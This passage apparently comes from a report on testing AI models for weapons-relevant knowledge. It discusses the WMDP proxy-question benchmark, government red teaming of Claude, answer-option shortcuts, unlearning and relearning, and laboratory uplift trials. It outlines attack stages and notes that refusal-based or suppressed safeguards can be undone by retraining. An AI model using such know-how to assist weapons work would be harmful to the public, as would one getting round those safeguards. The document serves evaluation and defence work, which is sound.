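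WMDP has no nuclear section, despite its name. Secrecy law is a likely reason, though the team may have been more worried about biology. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on 3 December with a Washington policy institute, presents a newer public benchmark that avoids the problem by testing how models respond to scenarios about nuclear policy rather than whether they know weapons science.

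### Government tests behind closed doors

Testing a model on nuclear secrets requires people and computers cleared to handle them. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October the White House told the department to develop infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests of AI models, including tests that use Restricted Data. NNSA has since told Congress that it uses red teaming to reduce the risk of an adversary misusing AI.

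The public has learned little about what the models knew. In August 2025 Anthropic described a year of this red teaming, but the figures it released concern a filter that it and NNSA built afterwards. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate worrying nuclear conversations from benign ones, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a program that labels conversations, tested it on several hundred artificial prompts, and sent the results to NNSA to check.

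The arrangement worked because a label of "harmful" or "benign" reveals much less than an answer does. Like a refusal test, it did not require NNSA to provide an answer key.

The program caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

$$1 - (1 - 0.948)\,h = 0.962$$

which gives $h \approx 0.73$. Only about a quarter of the prompts were benign, so the perfect record on false alarms rests on perhaps a hundred examples. In real use the program did flag some innocent conversations about events in the Middle East, which a further check then cleared.

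Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets during training, the filter has nothing to protect. Her challenge is fair, given how little evidence the company publishes. One possible reply, based on the government's argument against *The Progressive*, is that a model might assemble public facts into something officials would classify. The red teaming presumably examined whether Claude could do so, but outsiders can't see the results.

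A university group also cannot easily get its own model tested in this way. Zhang and Henderson write that private conversations with the government may work for a few large companies, and call for a clear process that smaller developers could use.

### Whether university oversight reaches a question set

Universities also review research that could be misused, but the American system focuses on laboratory work. The federal policy of May 2024 on dual-use research applies to experiments with particular pathogens and toxins if the results could be dangerous. It only encourages oversight of computer models that might help design such agents. Writing 500 questions from published papers involves no pathogen or experiment, so the policy's requirements would not apply. A presidential order of May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace the policy, so a group starting work in 2026 would need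 to check the current wording with its university.

Germany defines the problem more broadly. Since 2014 its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, have recommended that research institutions set up ethics committees for "security-relevant" research in any discipline. Research falls into this category if others could misuse the results to cause serious harm, even if it involves no listed organism. A benchmark with a dangerous answer key could easily qualify. However, these committees mainly advise, so they would be more likely to raise concerns about a computer scientist's project than to ban it.

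### Prohibition and deterrence

Few of these rules prohibit biology or chemistry benchmarks outright. An American university group that writes questions from open sources and publishes them all has strong legal protection, and WMDP shows that a team in a weaker legal position could publish thousands of questions. The main legal difficulty arises when the group withholds questions, and even then it usually only has to find out whether it needs a licence.

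Uncertainty about the rules can still stop a project. The Congressional Research Service (2006) described an older American principle that federally funded academic research should be either classified or unrestricted, and reported that officials had increasingly put controls on unclassified work since 2001. Researchers can no longer assume they are free to share unclassified work. Export violations can bring large fines and prison sentences, while the reward for a benchmark is a paper. A university lawyer loses nothing by rejecting a project that would have been legal. Rejected projects produce no paper, so it's hard to tell how often this happens.

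The argument that the law keeps academics from building these benchmarks is therefore weak for biology and chemistry and strong for nuclear weapons. But nuclear secrecy also restricts companies and nonprofits. Anthropic has far more money than any professor and still needed the government's help to test its own model. The law therefore can't explain why academics in particular would have failed to build a nuclear benchmark.

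## How proxy questions are built

A benchmark can measure hazardous knowledge without containing much of it by using proxy questions. Its makers choose questions that are safe enough to publish, but where the ability to answer them correlates with having knowledge too dangerous to publish. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, released in March 2024.

### The gap in earlier tests

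Government institutions and the largest AI companies were already testing models for hazardous knowledge by early 2024. Li and colleagues objected that most of these tests were private and that the tests covered only a few specific routes to misuse. The Center for AI Safety, which convened their project with Scale AI, made the same criticisms for a wider audience in AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*.

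Narrow coverage matters most when a developer tries to fix a problem that a test has revealed. Suppose a company tests its model on three routes, finds that the model knows all of them, and retrains it until it fails on those three. The results will then look reassuring even if the model still knows ten other routes. Outsiders can't point this out because they can't see which three the company chose.

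Keeping questions secret lets a tester ask directly about the most dangerous steps. The WMDP Benchmark gives up that directness so that it can publish thousands of questions on many topics. The questions are meant both to measure hazardous knowledge in models and to give researchers a target for unlearning. The paper also suggests that policymakers could use the score as an inexpensive first screen, with models above some threshold going on to a more thorough examination, such as red teaming with biosecurity experts. Questions for a first screen don't have to be dangerous, as long as the scores identify most of the models that need a closer look.

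### Three levels of knowledge

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red levels. Green is general knowledge that a model ought to keep, yellow is knowledge close to the hazard but safe enough to publish, and red is hazardous knowledge. Every WMDP question is meant to test yellow knowledge.

A secret recipe shows how the levels differ. Suppose a family firm sells a fermented plum sauce. A former employee's notebook may have ended up online, and the family wants to know whether chatbots have learned the recipe from it. The fact that salt slows spoilage is green, since any cookery book explains it. The full list of quantities and steps is red. How to keep salted plums free of mould for six months is yellow, because few people know it but anyone who makes the sauce must, and it doesn't give the recipe away.

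Green questions would make a poor test, because a chatbot could answer all of them without knowing anything about the sauce. The family could never publish the red questions, though they would make an excellent test. The same reasoning applies to unlearning, since a chatbot that forgot the green facts would be useless in any kitchen, and nobody can give outside researchers the red facts to remove. The hope is that a method that removes the yellow knowledge will also remove the red knowledge.

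That hope depends on a real connection between the two levels. An obscure question about the history of plum farming might be just as hard as the one about mould, but the family would learn nothing about the recipe from a chatbot's answer to it.

### Precursors, neighbours and components

The WMDP team used three kinds of connection between a proxy question and its target.

A precursor is knowledge that someone needs before they can reach the target. Anyone making the plum sauce must first learn to keep the plums free of mould, so the mould question tests a precursor. The paper gives an example from biology, where some published research comes before more dangerous work that could build on it.

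A neighbour is a question on a similar topic that falls just on the safe side of the boundary. For example, the family could ask about a rival firm's published recipe for fermented apricot sauce. Making the plum sauce doesn't require the apricot recipe, but a chatbot trained on obscure texts about fermented fruit was probably trained on both. The paper uses chemistry as its example because questions on a single chemical topic can range from harmless to very dangerous.

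A component is one part of the target. The plum sauce contains salt smoked in an unusual way, and the family could ask how to smoke it. The answer reveals one part of the recipe, but not the others or how they fit together. The paper's example is a cyberweapon, which needs several parts. Some of these have innocent uses, so the team favoured parts that are mainly useful for attack. The family would likewise avoid asking how to boil sugar, even if the sauce contains it, because a chatbot made to forget this would be worse at helping with desserts in general.

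Invented results for 100 chatbots illustrate how much each kind of question could reveal. Twenty of the chatbots can give the secret recipe, and for simplicity none guesses.

| Question answered correctly | Among the 20 that know the recipe | Among the 80 that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Mould (precursor) | 20 | 40 |
| Apricot sauce (neighbour) | 16 | 8 |
| Smoked salt (component) | 20 | 5 |

A chatbot that fails the mould question can't know the recipe, so a failure is very useful to the family. But only 20 of the 60 chatbots that answer it correctly know the recipe, so a correct answer means a one in three chance that a chatbot knows it. A correct answer about apricots raises the chance to two in three. However, four chatbots that know the plum recipe never read about apricots, so failing this question is less reassuring than failing the other two. A correct answer to the smoked salt question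 raises the chance most, to four in five, but this is also the only question whose published answer gives away part of the recipe. Proxy questions tend to become both more informative and more hazardous as they get closer to their target.

### From threat models to questions

The experts needed to know which targets mattered before they could use these relations, and they took the targets from threat models. For chemistry, Li and colleagues divided an attack into obtaining materials, making the substance, purifying and checking it, moving it unnoticed, and using it. They assumed the attacker would have to work outside a regulated laboratory, which changes what he needs to know. For cybersecurity, the stages run from studying a victim to keeping control of a computer after breaking into it. The biology questions cover six topics and mostly test knowledge of how to develop or use resources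 that already exist.

The team gave some stages more questions than others. About 62% of the current cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them, because the team expected AI to help less skilled attackers most at that stage. Only 20 questions, or 1%, cover the initial study of the target. In chemistry, the largest category, general knowledge of the substances and their properties, has 127 of the 408 questions, and the smallest, avoiding detection, has 15. A chemistry score therefore depends more on a model's background knowledge than on its ability to help with any one step.

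One objection to this approach is that attackers also need materials and equipment, and if a lack of these is what stops most of them, a test of knowledge measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues offer three replies for biology: automated laboratories and outsourcing may reduce the practical obstacles, some knowledge helps a person get around them, and knowledge of a more dangerous agent makes a successful attack worse even if success is no more likely.

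The reply about automation is a forecast that could turn out wrong. The point about severity is arithmetic. If an attack has a fixed chance $p$ of succeeding and would cause harm $s$, the expected harm is $p \times s$, which doubles when $s$ doubles. But this reasoning assumes that the more dangerous agent is no harder to produce, which may often be false. The reply about getting around obstacles seems the strongest, because on that view, knowledge and practical obstacles aren't separate. None of these replies shows that a high score means a model could help much with an attack, but they give a reason to measure the knowledge.

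### Flagging and cross-checking

After the questions were written, subject experts flagged any they considered sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. Each expert relied on their own idea of what was risky, so none had to persuade the others. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields for sensitivity. The cybersecurity questions did not get this second check. Finally, outside lawyers reviewed the benchmark.

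Extra experts help because they can catch sensitive questions that others miss. If each expert notices 70% of the sensitive questions, one expert would miss 30 out of 100, but three working independently would miss only about three, provided one objection is enough to remove a question. The true number would be higher because experts in a field have read the same papers and worry about the same things, so their mistakes overlap.

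Dropping a question after a single objection makes the benchmark safer to publish but a less direct measure of hazardous knowledge. If the family asks three cooks to strike out anything that hints at the recipe, they will probably remove the smoked salt question and keep the apricot question. The remaining questions are on average further from the target than the ones first proposed, so the benchmark relies more heavily on the assumption that scores on its questions correlate with knowledge of the target.

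Checking questions one at a time also can't detect a danger that comes from the collection as a whole. Li and colleagues concede that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and say they reduced that risk by filtering. Filtering removes the worst individual facts, but the choice of remaining questions still reveals something about the experts' priorities.

### The size of the benchmark

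The team later released a smaller version of WMDP, and most of the questions it lost were in biology and cybersecurity.

| Field | First release | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

The cut removed 16% of the biology questions, 11% of those on cybersecurity and 1% of those on chemistry. Scores hardly changed. Between the first release and the revised version, the small model Zephyr-7B went from 65.5% to 63.7% on biology and from 42.9% to 44.0% on cybersecurity. Results from the two versions are roughly comparable, but when models differ by only a point or two, it matters which version each tester used.

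ICML, one of the field's leading conferences, published the paper by Li and colleagues in 2024 with the smaller set of questions. The conference's reviewers evidently did not see the use of proxy questions, or the withholding of the most sensitive ones, as a reason to reject the paper.

### The check on 122 withheld questions

During filtering, the team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private set, which makes it possible to test the design. If the public questions are good proxies, a model's accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on the private ones, and unlearning the public material should also lower its private score.

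Li and colleagues tried this with one model, Zephyr-7B, which they tested before and after unlearning with RMU, a method that had replaced their earlier one, CUT. Further experiments had shown that CUT worked by making the model's activations on hazardous text much larger, which stopped later parts of the model from processing them. RMU gets the same effect by pushing the activations in a random direction. The team had first thought that CUT worked by pushing a model from expertise towards ignorance.

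On the public biology questions, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%. The paper plots the scores on the private questions without giving exact figures, and reports that they were similar to the public scores before and after unlearning. It concludes that WMDP is "a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge".

These results support the design. The model could answer many of the private questions before unlearning. If they had been too specialised for it, a good public score would have been little evidence about the most dangerous material. Unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on both the public and private questions. If it had removed only the public answers, a developer who relied on WMDP would have wrongly believed that a dangerous model was safe. The results also imply that a small, free model could already answer well over half of the questions that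 experts considered too sensitive to print, which is worrying.

But the evidence comes from only two comparisons on one model, one before unlearning and one after. With 122 questions, a score near 64% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a model's private and public scores could differ by eight or nine points through chance alone. Testing one model also can't show whether the public questions rank models in the same order as the private ones, which a developer choosing among twenty models would want to know.

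General ability could explain the match before unlearning. *Safetywashing* reported an 87.5% correlation between WMDP biology accuracy and general ability. If scores on the private questions had the same correlation with general ability, and nothing else connected the two sets, the two sets of scores would still correlate at about $0.875 \times 0.875$, or 77%. The team would have needed to show that WMDP predicts the private scores better than an ordinary biology exam does, which is impossible with a single model.

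The match between public and private scores after unlearning seems harder to attribute to a loss of general ability, which mostly survived. But Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions, which come from a general exam with no connection to weapons, also fell almost to chance. RMU evidently damages most of what a model knows about virology, so it would probably have lowered the private scores even if the WMDP questions had been mediocre proxies, as long as the private questions concerned the same part of biology. The drop in private scores matters a great deal to a developer because it shows that unlearning carried over to the sensitive questions, but it is weaker evidence that the public questions were well chosen.

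The private and public questions also came from the same project and the same threat models. They differ mainly in that someone objected to the private ones. A stricter check would use sensitive questions written by a separate team that had never seen WMDP.

Finally, the check covers only biology. The team reported no private set for chemistry or cybersecurity, so the comparison can't show whether neighbours work as well in chemistry as precursors may in biology, or whether a model that knows the components of a cyberweapon could assemble them. Other researchers can't extend the check because they don't have the 122 questions.

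### Which barriers the design overcame

Proxy questions largely removed the conflict with the norm of open release. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark*, a page on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the full public set alongside a collection of biology texts for unlearning. A university group can download both and run its own experiments without asking permission. The team withheld 122 questions, but the public ones were enough to support a paper, as conferences require when part of a benchmark is hidden. The drawback of open release is that later models can train on the answer key.

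The design reduced the information hazard without removing it. A reader who studies every WMDP question learns less than one who studies the withheld questions, and less still than one who has the knowledge both sets represent. Nobody has measured what a reader gains from any of these, so the size of the differences is unknown. The team compared a model's scores on the two sets, which gives evidence about whether the questions are good proxies but not about whether they are safe.

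Proxy questions also lowered the legal risk. Material one step away from a weapon is less likely to count as controlled technical data, and most of the questions were going to be public, which brings them under the exemption for published information. The withheld questions don't have that exemption, and the team still paid for a legal review. Proxy questions help little with nuclear weapons, because someone has to confirm that each question covers a precursor or component of the secret, and American law forbids the people who know the secret from doing so.

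Combining proxy questions with unlearning had a large effect on academic credit. Proxy questions made it possible to publish the test, and the unlearning contest gave other groups a reason to use it. If the test had been private, its owners would have had to run every contest entry themselves. A company whose new model gets a high WMDP score still has no reason to advertise the result.

Proxy questions still required experts, and arguably increased the need for them. The writer of a proxy question has to understand the dangerous target well, find a safer topic that is part of it or closely resembles it, and then judge whether the safer question reveals too much about the target. Li and colleagues drew on more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and companies for this work, at a cost of over $200,000.

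Proxy questions work on the same principle as exams, in which teachers ask about a sample of a subject and assume that students who know the sample know the rest. A university group that thought of applying this principle to weapons in 2022 could have designed much the same benchmark on paper, but it would then have needed to find virologists and chemists who knew which questions to leave out.

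## What a score on proxy questions shows

Suppose the family that sells plum sauce puts 100 publishable questions about fermented fruit to a chatbot, and it gets 85 right. The family wants to know whether a stranger could use the chatbot to copy the sauce. To conclude that from the score, it has to assume four things:

1. The chatbot knows the answers, and didn't find them by a trick that works on multiple-choice tests.
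2. A chatbot that knows these answers also knows the secret recipe, which none of the questions asked for.
3. It can combine the recipe with whatever else it knows into complete instructions that work.
4. A stranger in a kitchen can follow the instructions, notice when something goes wrong and fix it.

Anyone who infers danger from a WMDP score makes the same assumptions. The check on 122 withheld questions supports only the assumption about secret knowledge, and only for one small model.

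In its June 2025 review of developers' biological tests, Epoch AI argued that a low score on such a benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous", because a model is dangerous only if all four assumptions hold. If the model can't answer the questions, the first assumption fails, but if it can, the later ones are still untested. However, a low score is reassuring only if the model actually lacks the knowledge and an attacker needs it, and a high score may not even show that the model knows the answers.

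### Picking an answer without seeing the question

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then offers them London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who couldn't have named the city can pick it from the list. Both versions test knowledge of geography, but the list lets people find the answer by ruling out the capitals of England, France and Italy.

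O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option on WMDP's biology questions scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The question writers probably added qualifications to the right answers to make them strictly true, and took less care over the wrong ones.

O'Brien and colleagues were training models from scratch on text without documents about dual-use biology, which they had filtered out, and needed a cleaner measure of how little the models knew. They gave three other models only the four answer options from each WMDP item, without the question. The models still picked the right answer 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. One of them reportedly had no training data from after December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

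All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. They then scored their own models on both subsets.

| Training text | All 1,273 questions (%) | 405 dropped (%) | 868 kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
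| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Filtered | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

After the usual correction for guessing, the unfiltered model's estimated knowledge of the material is 37% on the full test, but only 24% on the robust subset. The shortcuts also made filtering look less effective. Filtering appears to cut the model's knowledge by 42% on the full test and by 51% on the robust subset.

Some of the 405 dropped questions probably do test knowledge, though. For example, the options in a question about plums might be "salt draws water out of the fruit" and three false statements about salt. A cook could use real knowledge to choose the true statement without seeing the question. The scores in the table suggest that the models often did the same. Filtering out biology lowered the score by more than 16 points on the dropped questions, compared with 9 points on the remaining ones, and a habit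 of choosing long answers shouldn't depend on having read much biology. The robust subset is therefore probably harder than the full test as well as cleaner, and 43% may understate what the unfiltered model knows.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried hiding the list of options. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for the answer's length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. They used only the 1,076 questions that make sense without a list, which excluded those with options such as "all of the above". The filtered models scored at about chance in this format, so much of what they still got right on the ordinary test probably came from comparing the options.

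### When a low score is reassuring

A low score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that the tester failed to get it out. Refusals are the obvious example of such a failure, but the scoring method can also cause one. For its chemistry results, the *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, compares the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the question. This standard method makes models easy to compare, but a model that would normally reason for a page before answering gets no chance to do so. Its score may be well below what a patient user could get from it.

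A model might also score low because it is unfamiliar with the test format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by further training their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened to remove hazardous biology. Scores on the robust subset rose by about two percentage points for the filtered and unfiltered models alike. The filtered model still scored well below the unfiltered one, so it evidently lacked knowledge of the biology, not just practice with the format.

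A low score doesn't show whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge or still holds it but can't currently use it. O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data with models trained on unfiltered data and then subjected to circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous text. Both kinds of model did badly on the hazard questions. After further training on ordinary, non-hazardous Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models soon recovered their hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models did not. The filtered models also resisted relearning well during 10,000 steps of further training on the biology papers themselves. Two models with the same low score can therefore pose quite different risks once anyone can download and retrain them.

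Even a real gap in a model's knowledge may not matter if the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did poorly without the abstract and well with it. A score from a test without internet access is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues partly answer this worry by noting that a person with a search engine could read the abstract without the model's help. That holds for a single abstract but is less convincing for a task that involves finding and reconciling fifty papers.

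WMDP's total score combines questions on precursor knowledge, which an attacker needs, with questions on neighbouring topics, which an attacker may not need, so it does not show which kind of knowledge a model has.

A low score on proxy questions is reassuring only under fairly demanding conditions. A model probably lacks the hazardous knowledge if it was never trained on the material, answers in full without refusing, and does badly in more than one format. If it scores badly because its developer trained it to refuse or suppressed what it had learned, the score reflects a safeguard that an attacker may be able to remove.

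### Scores near the ceiling

In 2026 the more common problem is a high score. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for the company's new programming model and three other models from 2025. Anyone can download all four. BioLP-Bench, in the last column, is a public test in which the model reads a laboratory protocol and has to find the mistake that would ruin the experiment. The questions are open-ended, and another model grades the answers.

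| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP chemistry (%) | BioLP-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | 15.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 | 12.5 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 64.6 | 17.7 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP biology. But gpt-oss-120b is nine points ahead on BioLP-Bench, well outside the margins of error, and also clearly leads on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer who looked only at WMDP would have concluded that the two models were equally capable in biology. Code World Model comes last on WMDP biology but second on BioLP-Bench, although its small lead there over Llama 4 Maverick could be due to chance.

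Chemistry scores have more room to rise. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives WMDP chemistry scores from 58.6% to 78.2% for a group of downloadable models, most of them much newer than the ones Meta compared. The highest score is only 1.7 points above Llama 4 Maverick's 76.5%. Meta and Reflection scored the test differently, and Reflection's method leaves out reasoning, so the small gap doesn't show that models have stopped learning chemistry. The chemistry section also has only 408 questions, which gives a score near 75% a margin of error of about four points either way.

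Saturation has made WMDP largely useless as a cheap first screen. A screen is useful if it clears some models, but a developer of large models can now assume that each new one will score too highly on biology to be cleared.

The benchmark is still useful for narrower purposes, such as research on unlearning and filtering, where a high starting score is welcome. A developer who has filtered its training text can use the test to detect a failed filter, because a score of 80% would mean that the filter hadn't worked. Meta uses WMDP and other tests to compare its model with ones already available. If the new model knows no more than models that people can already download, releasing it adds little risk, however high the scores are. This argument doesn't depend on knowing what score counts as dangerous. Its weakness is that every developer can make it in turn, and each release then becomes part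 of the baseline for the next one.

### One tier of evidence

Epoch AI reviewed what eight developers had published about biological risk. Benchmarks made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and WMDP was one of the three most commonly used. Epoch AI found no published biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It thought WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz, possibly because the designers were thinking more about unlearning than laboratory practice. Developers' private tests may have been better, but the published descriptions gave so little detail that Epoch AI couldn't tell what most of those tests measured.

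Epoch AI concluded that all these tests together were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But it also judged that Anthropic had been largely right to add stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model, because the tests couldn't rule the danger out either.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make a more basic criticism in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They describe an attack as a chain that runs from a malicious intention through materials, skilled laboratory work and testing to release. Access to information comes near the start, and they knew of no study that connected it empirically to the later stages. They therefore want testers to analyse the whole chain instead of concentrating on the knowledge a model has. They also reviewed four studies in which people planned attacks with a model's help. One had no comparison group. Two,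 with 45 and 100 participants, found no significant advantage over the internet alone. The fourth, from Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge its significance.

Those studies used models from 2023 and early 2024, and later results have superseded their finding about information. The argument about the chain doesn't depend on them, but it is easy to overinterpret. Suppose an attack has five stages and each succeeds one time in five. The whole attack succeeds one time in 3,125. A model that doubles the chance of success at one stage doubles the chance for the whole attack, to about one in 1,560. The chain keeps the absolute risk low, as Peppin and colleagues say, but help with one stage still raises that risk in proportion. Help matters less if the people who lack information also lack everything else, and more if a model helps with several stages.

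Defenders of benchmarks usually accept most of this. Batalis compares a safety test to a laboratory experiment, which measures one thing under particular conditions and can be sound without settling the larger question. Scientists keep such an experiment and add others that cover what it left out. Meta similarly arranges its biology and chemistry tests in tiers, starting with public benchmarks such as WMDP, then private tests of dual-use skills, then private tests of work that corresponds directly to dangerous agents or to deliberately chosen substitutes for them. This is a good defence for a developer that runs all the tiers and reports the results, but not for one that runs only the cheap public benchmarks or, like half of those in Epoch AI's review, publishes no results.

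### What people lose between the model and the task

Novices using a model lose some of its ability even on questions that involve no laboratory work. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems on a computer, access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. (The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.) Yet the best model working alone often did much better than people using models. On a test of molecular biology, it scored 49%, against 25% for novices with models and about 33% for experts without them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the best model scored 61% and novices with models scored 42%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, which lowers the score if they reject a correct one, and about half were unsure what to do when different models disagreed.

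On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, assisted novices outscored the best model, 28% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But some participants had found the exam's questions online, and the team ended that part of the study early.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows a starker contrast between models' test scores and their usefulness to novices. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, every model scored at least 48%, while the reference score for human experts was 31%. Reflection then gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory project on paper, with one of two models as their only source. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero, and one participant, who scored 56, earned most of the group's total points. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.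 But the trial had no comparison group with only the internet, so it couldn't measure uplift in the ordinary sense, and some participants may have failed because the models refused to help them. The participant who scored 56 also deserves attention, because people worry more about exceptional novices than about average ones.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on whether a person can act on a model's knowledge comes from a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues at the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group with language models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

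Hong and colleagues gave participants a goal for each task but no protocol, and made them choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try as often as they liked. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were switched off. The team had picked these models partly because they did well on biology benchmarks, so the trial tested almost directly how useful high-scoring models are in practice.

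Only four people with models and five without succeeded, far fewer than expected. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The separate tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had completed 21 of them. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit that was seldom enough for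 people to finish.

Several findings help explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions, using the right terms and including the relevant details, whereas a novice may leave out the detail that matters and may not recognise a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like. Two in five people with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the group with access came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without access became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

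### The reanalysis of the DNA task

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The reanalysis complicates many readers' conclusion that the trial proved hands-on skill was the obstacle. It concentrates on a part of the DNA task that involves no manual skill. Before assembling anything, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA would fit together, and by which method. A model with the right information could in principle solve this entirely on a computer.

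Of the 60 people in the group with models who requested materials, 56 requested the correct pieces, but many of them requested other pieces too. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) produced the right DNA. The original analysis had suggested that nearly everyone chose the right pieces. Since only 12 of those 56 people (21%) succeeded, the problem seemed to be the laboratory work.

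The transcripts of participants' conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues also noted in the original paper that models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended incorrect materials. The result was therefore poor partly because the models failed at something they ought to be good at.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general. Seventeen of the 29 failed even with a workable plan, so manual skill or luck clearly mattered. The reanalysis also suits a position SecureBio had argued a week earlier, in the essay by Jia and colleagues, that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence. However, the recount rests on notebook entries, which leave less room for interpretation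 than the transcripts do.

The reanalysis implies that benchmark scores overstated how much the 2025 models could help a novice, even on a problem that required no hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that those models coped badly with poorly written prompts, a weakness that a benchmark of carefully worded questions can't reveal. But the trial is not grounds for reassurance about later models. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. If wrong advice was a large part of the obstacle, a repeat of the trial could find a much bigger benefit, even though scores on a saturated benchmark would hardly have changed.

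### Which weaknesses come from publishing

WMDP is a weak measure of danger, but other publishable tests need not be. Several of its faults are unrelated to secrecy. Before release, Li and colleagues could have shown a model the options without the questions and rewritten any item it guessed correctly. They could also have made the wrong options as long as the right ones without revealing hazardous information.

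The one-answer format was also a choice. Meta has a private test of laboratory knowledge in two versions. On 200 questions with a single right answer, the four models in its report scored between 69.5% and 76.5%. On 100 questions where a model had to mark every right answer, they scored between 28.7% and 42.2%. The questions differ, and guessing works less often in the second version, so the format doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, the second version leaves far more room to tell models apart. A public benchmark could use this format, but its answer key would confirm several facts per question instead of one. BioLP-Bench, which is public and difficult, has no answer options.

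Li and colleagues had a good reason to prefer simple questions, because they wanted other groups to compete at unlearning on small, free models. On BioLP-Bench, where much larger models score 12% to 25%, a model like Zephyr-7B would probably have started near zero, so nobody could have shown that an unlearning method worked. A benchmark designed for that purpose was unlikely to be the best way to judge whether a leading model could help an attacker.

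Keeping the questions secret also doesn't close the largest gap, which is between what a model can answer and what a person can do with the answer. Like WMDP, Meta's private tests consist of written questions and leave out hands-on skill.

Publishing a test creates two problems that better design can't remove. The makers have to keep the questions some distance from the knowledge that worries them, and later models may train on the answers. Better questions also tend to have more hazardous answers. A careful team could have published a considerably better test than WMDP in 2024, but it would have been less informative than the best test the team could have kept private.

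## Hashed answers, restricted access and harmless stand-in tasks

Proxy questions are safer to publish because they ask about related knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. Test makers can also ask about the hazardous knowledge directly and either hash the answer key or let only trusted organisations run the test. Another option is to have a model do the same kind of work on something harmless.

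### An answer key that nobody can read

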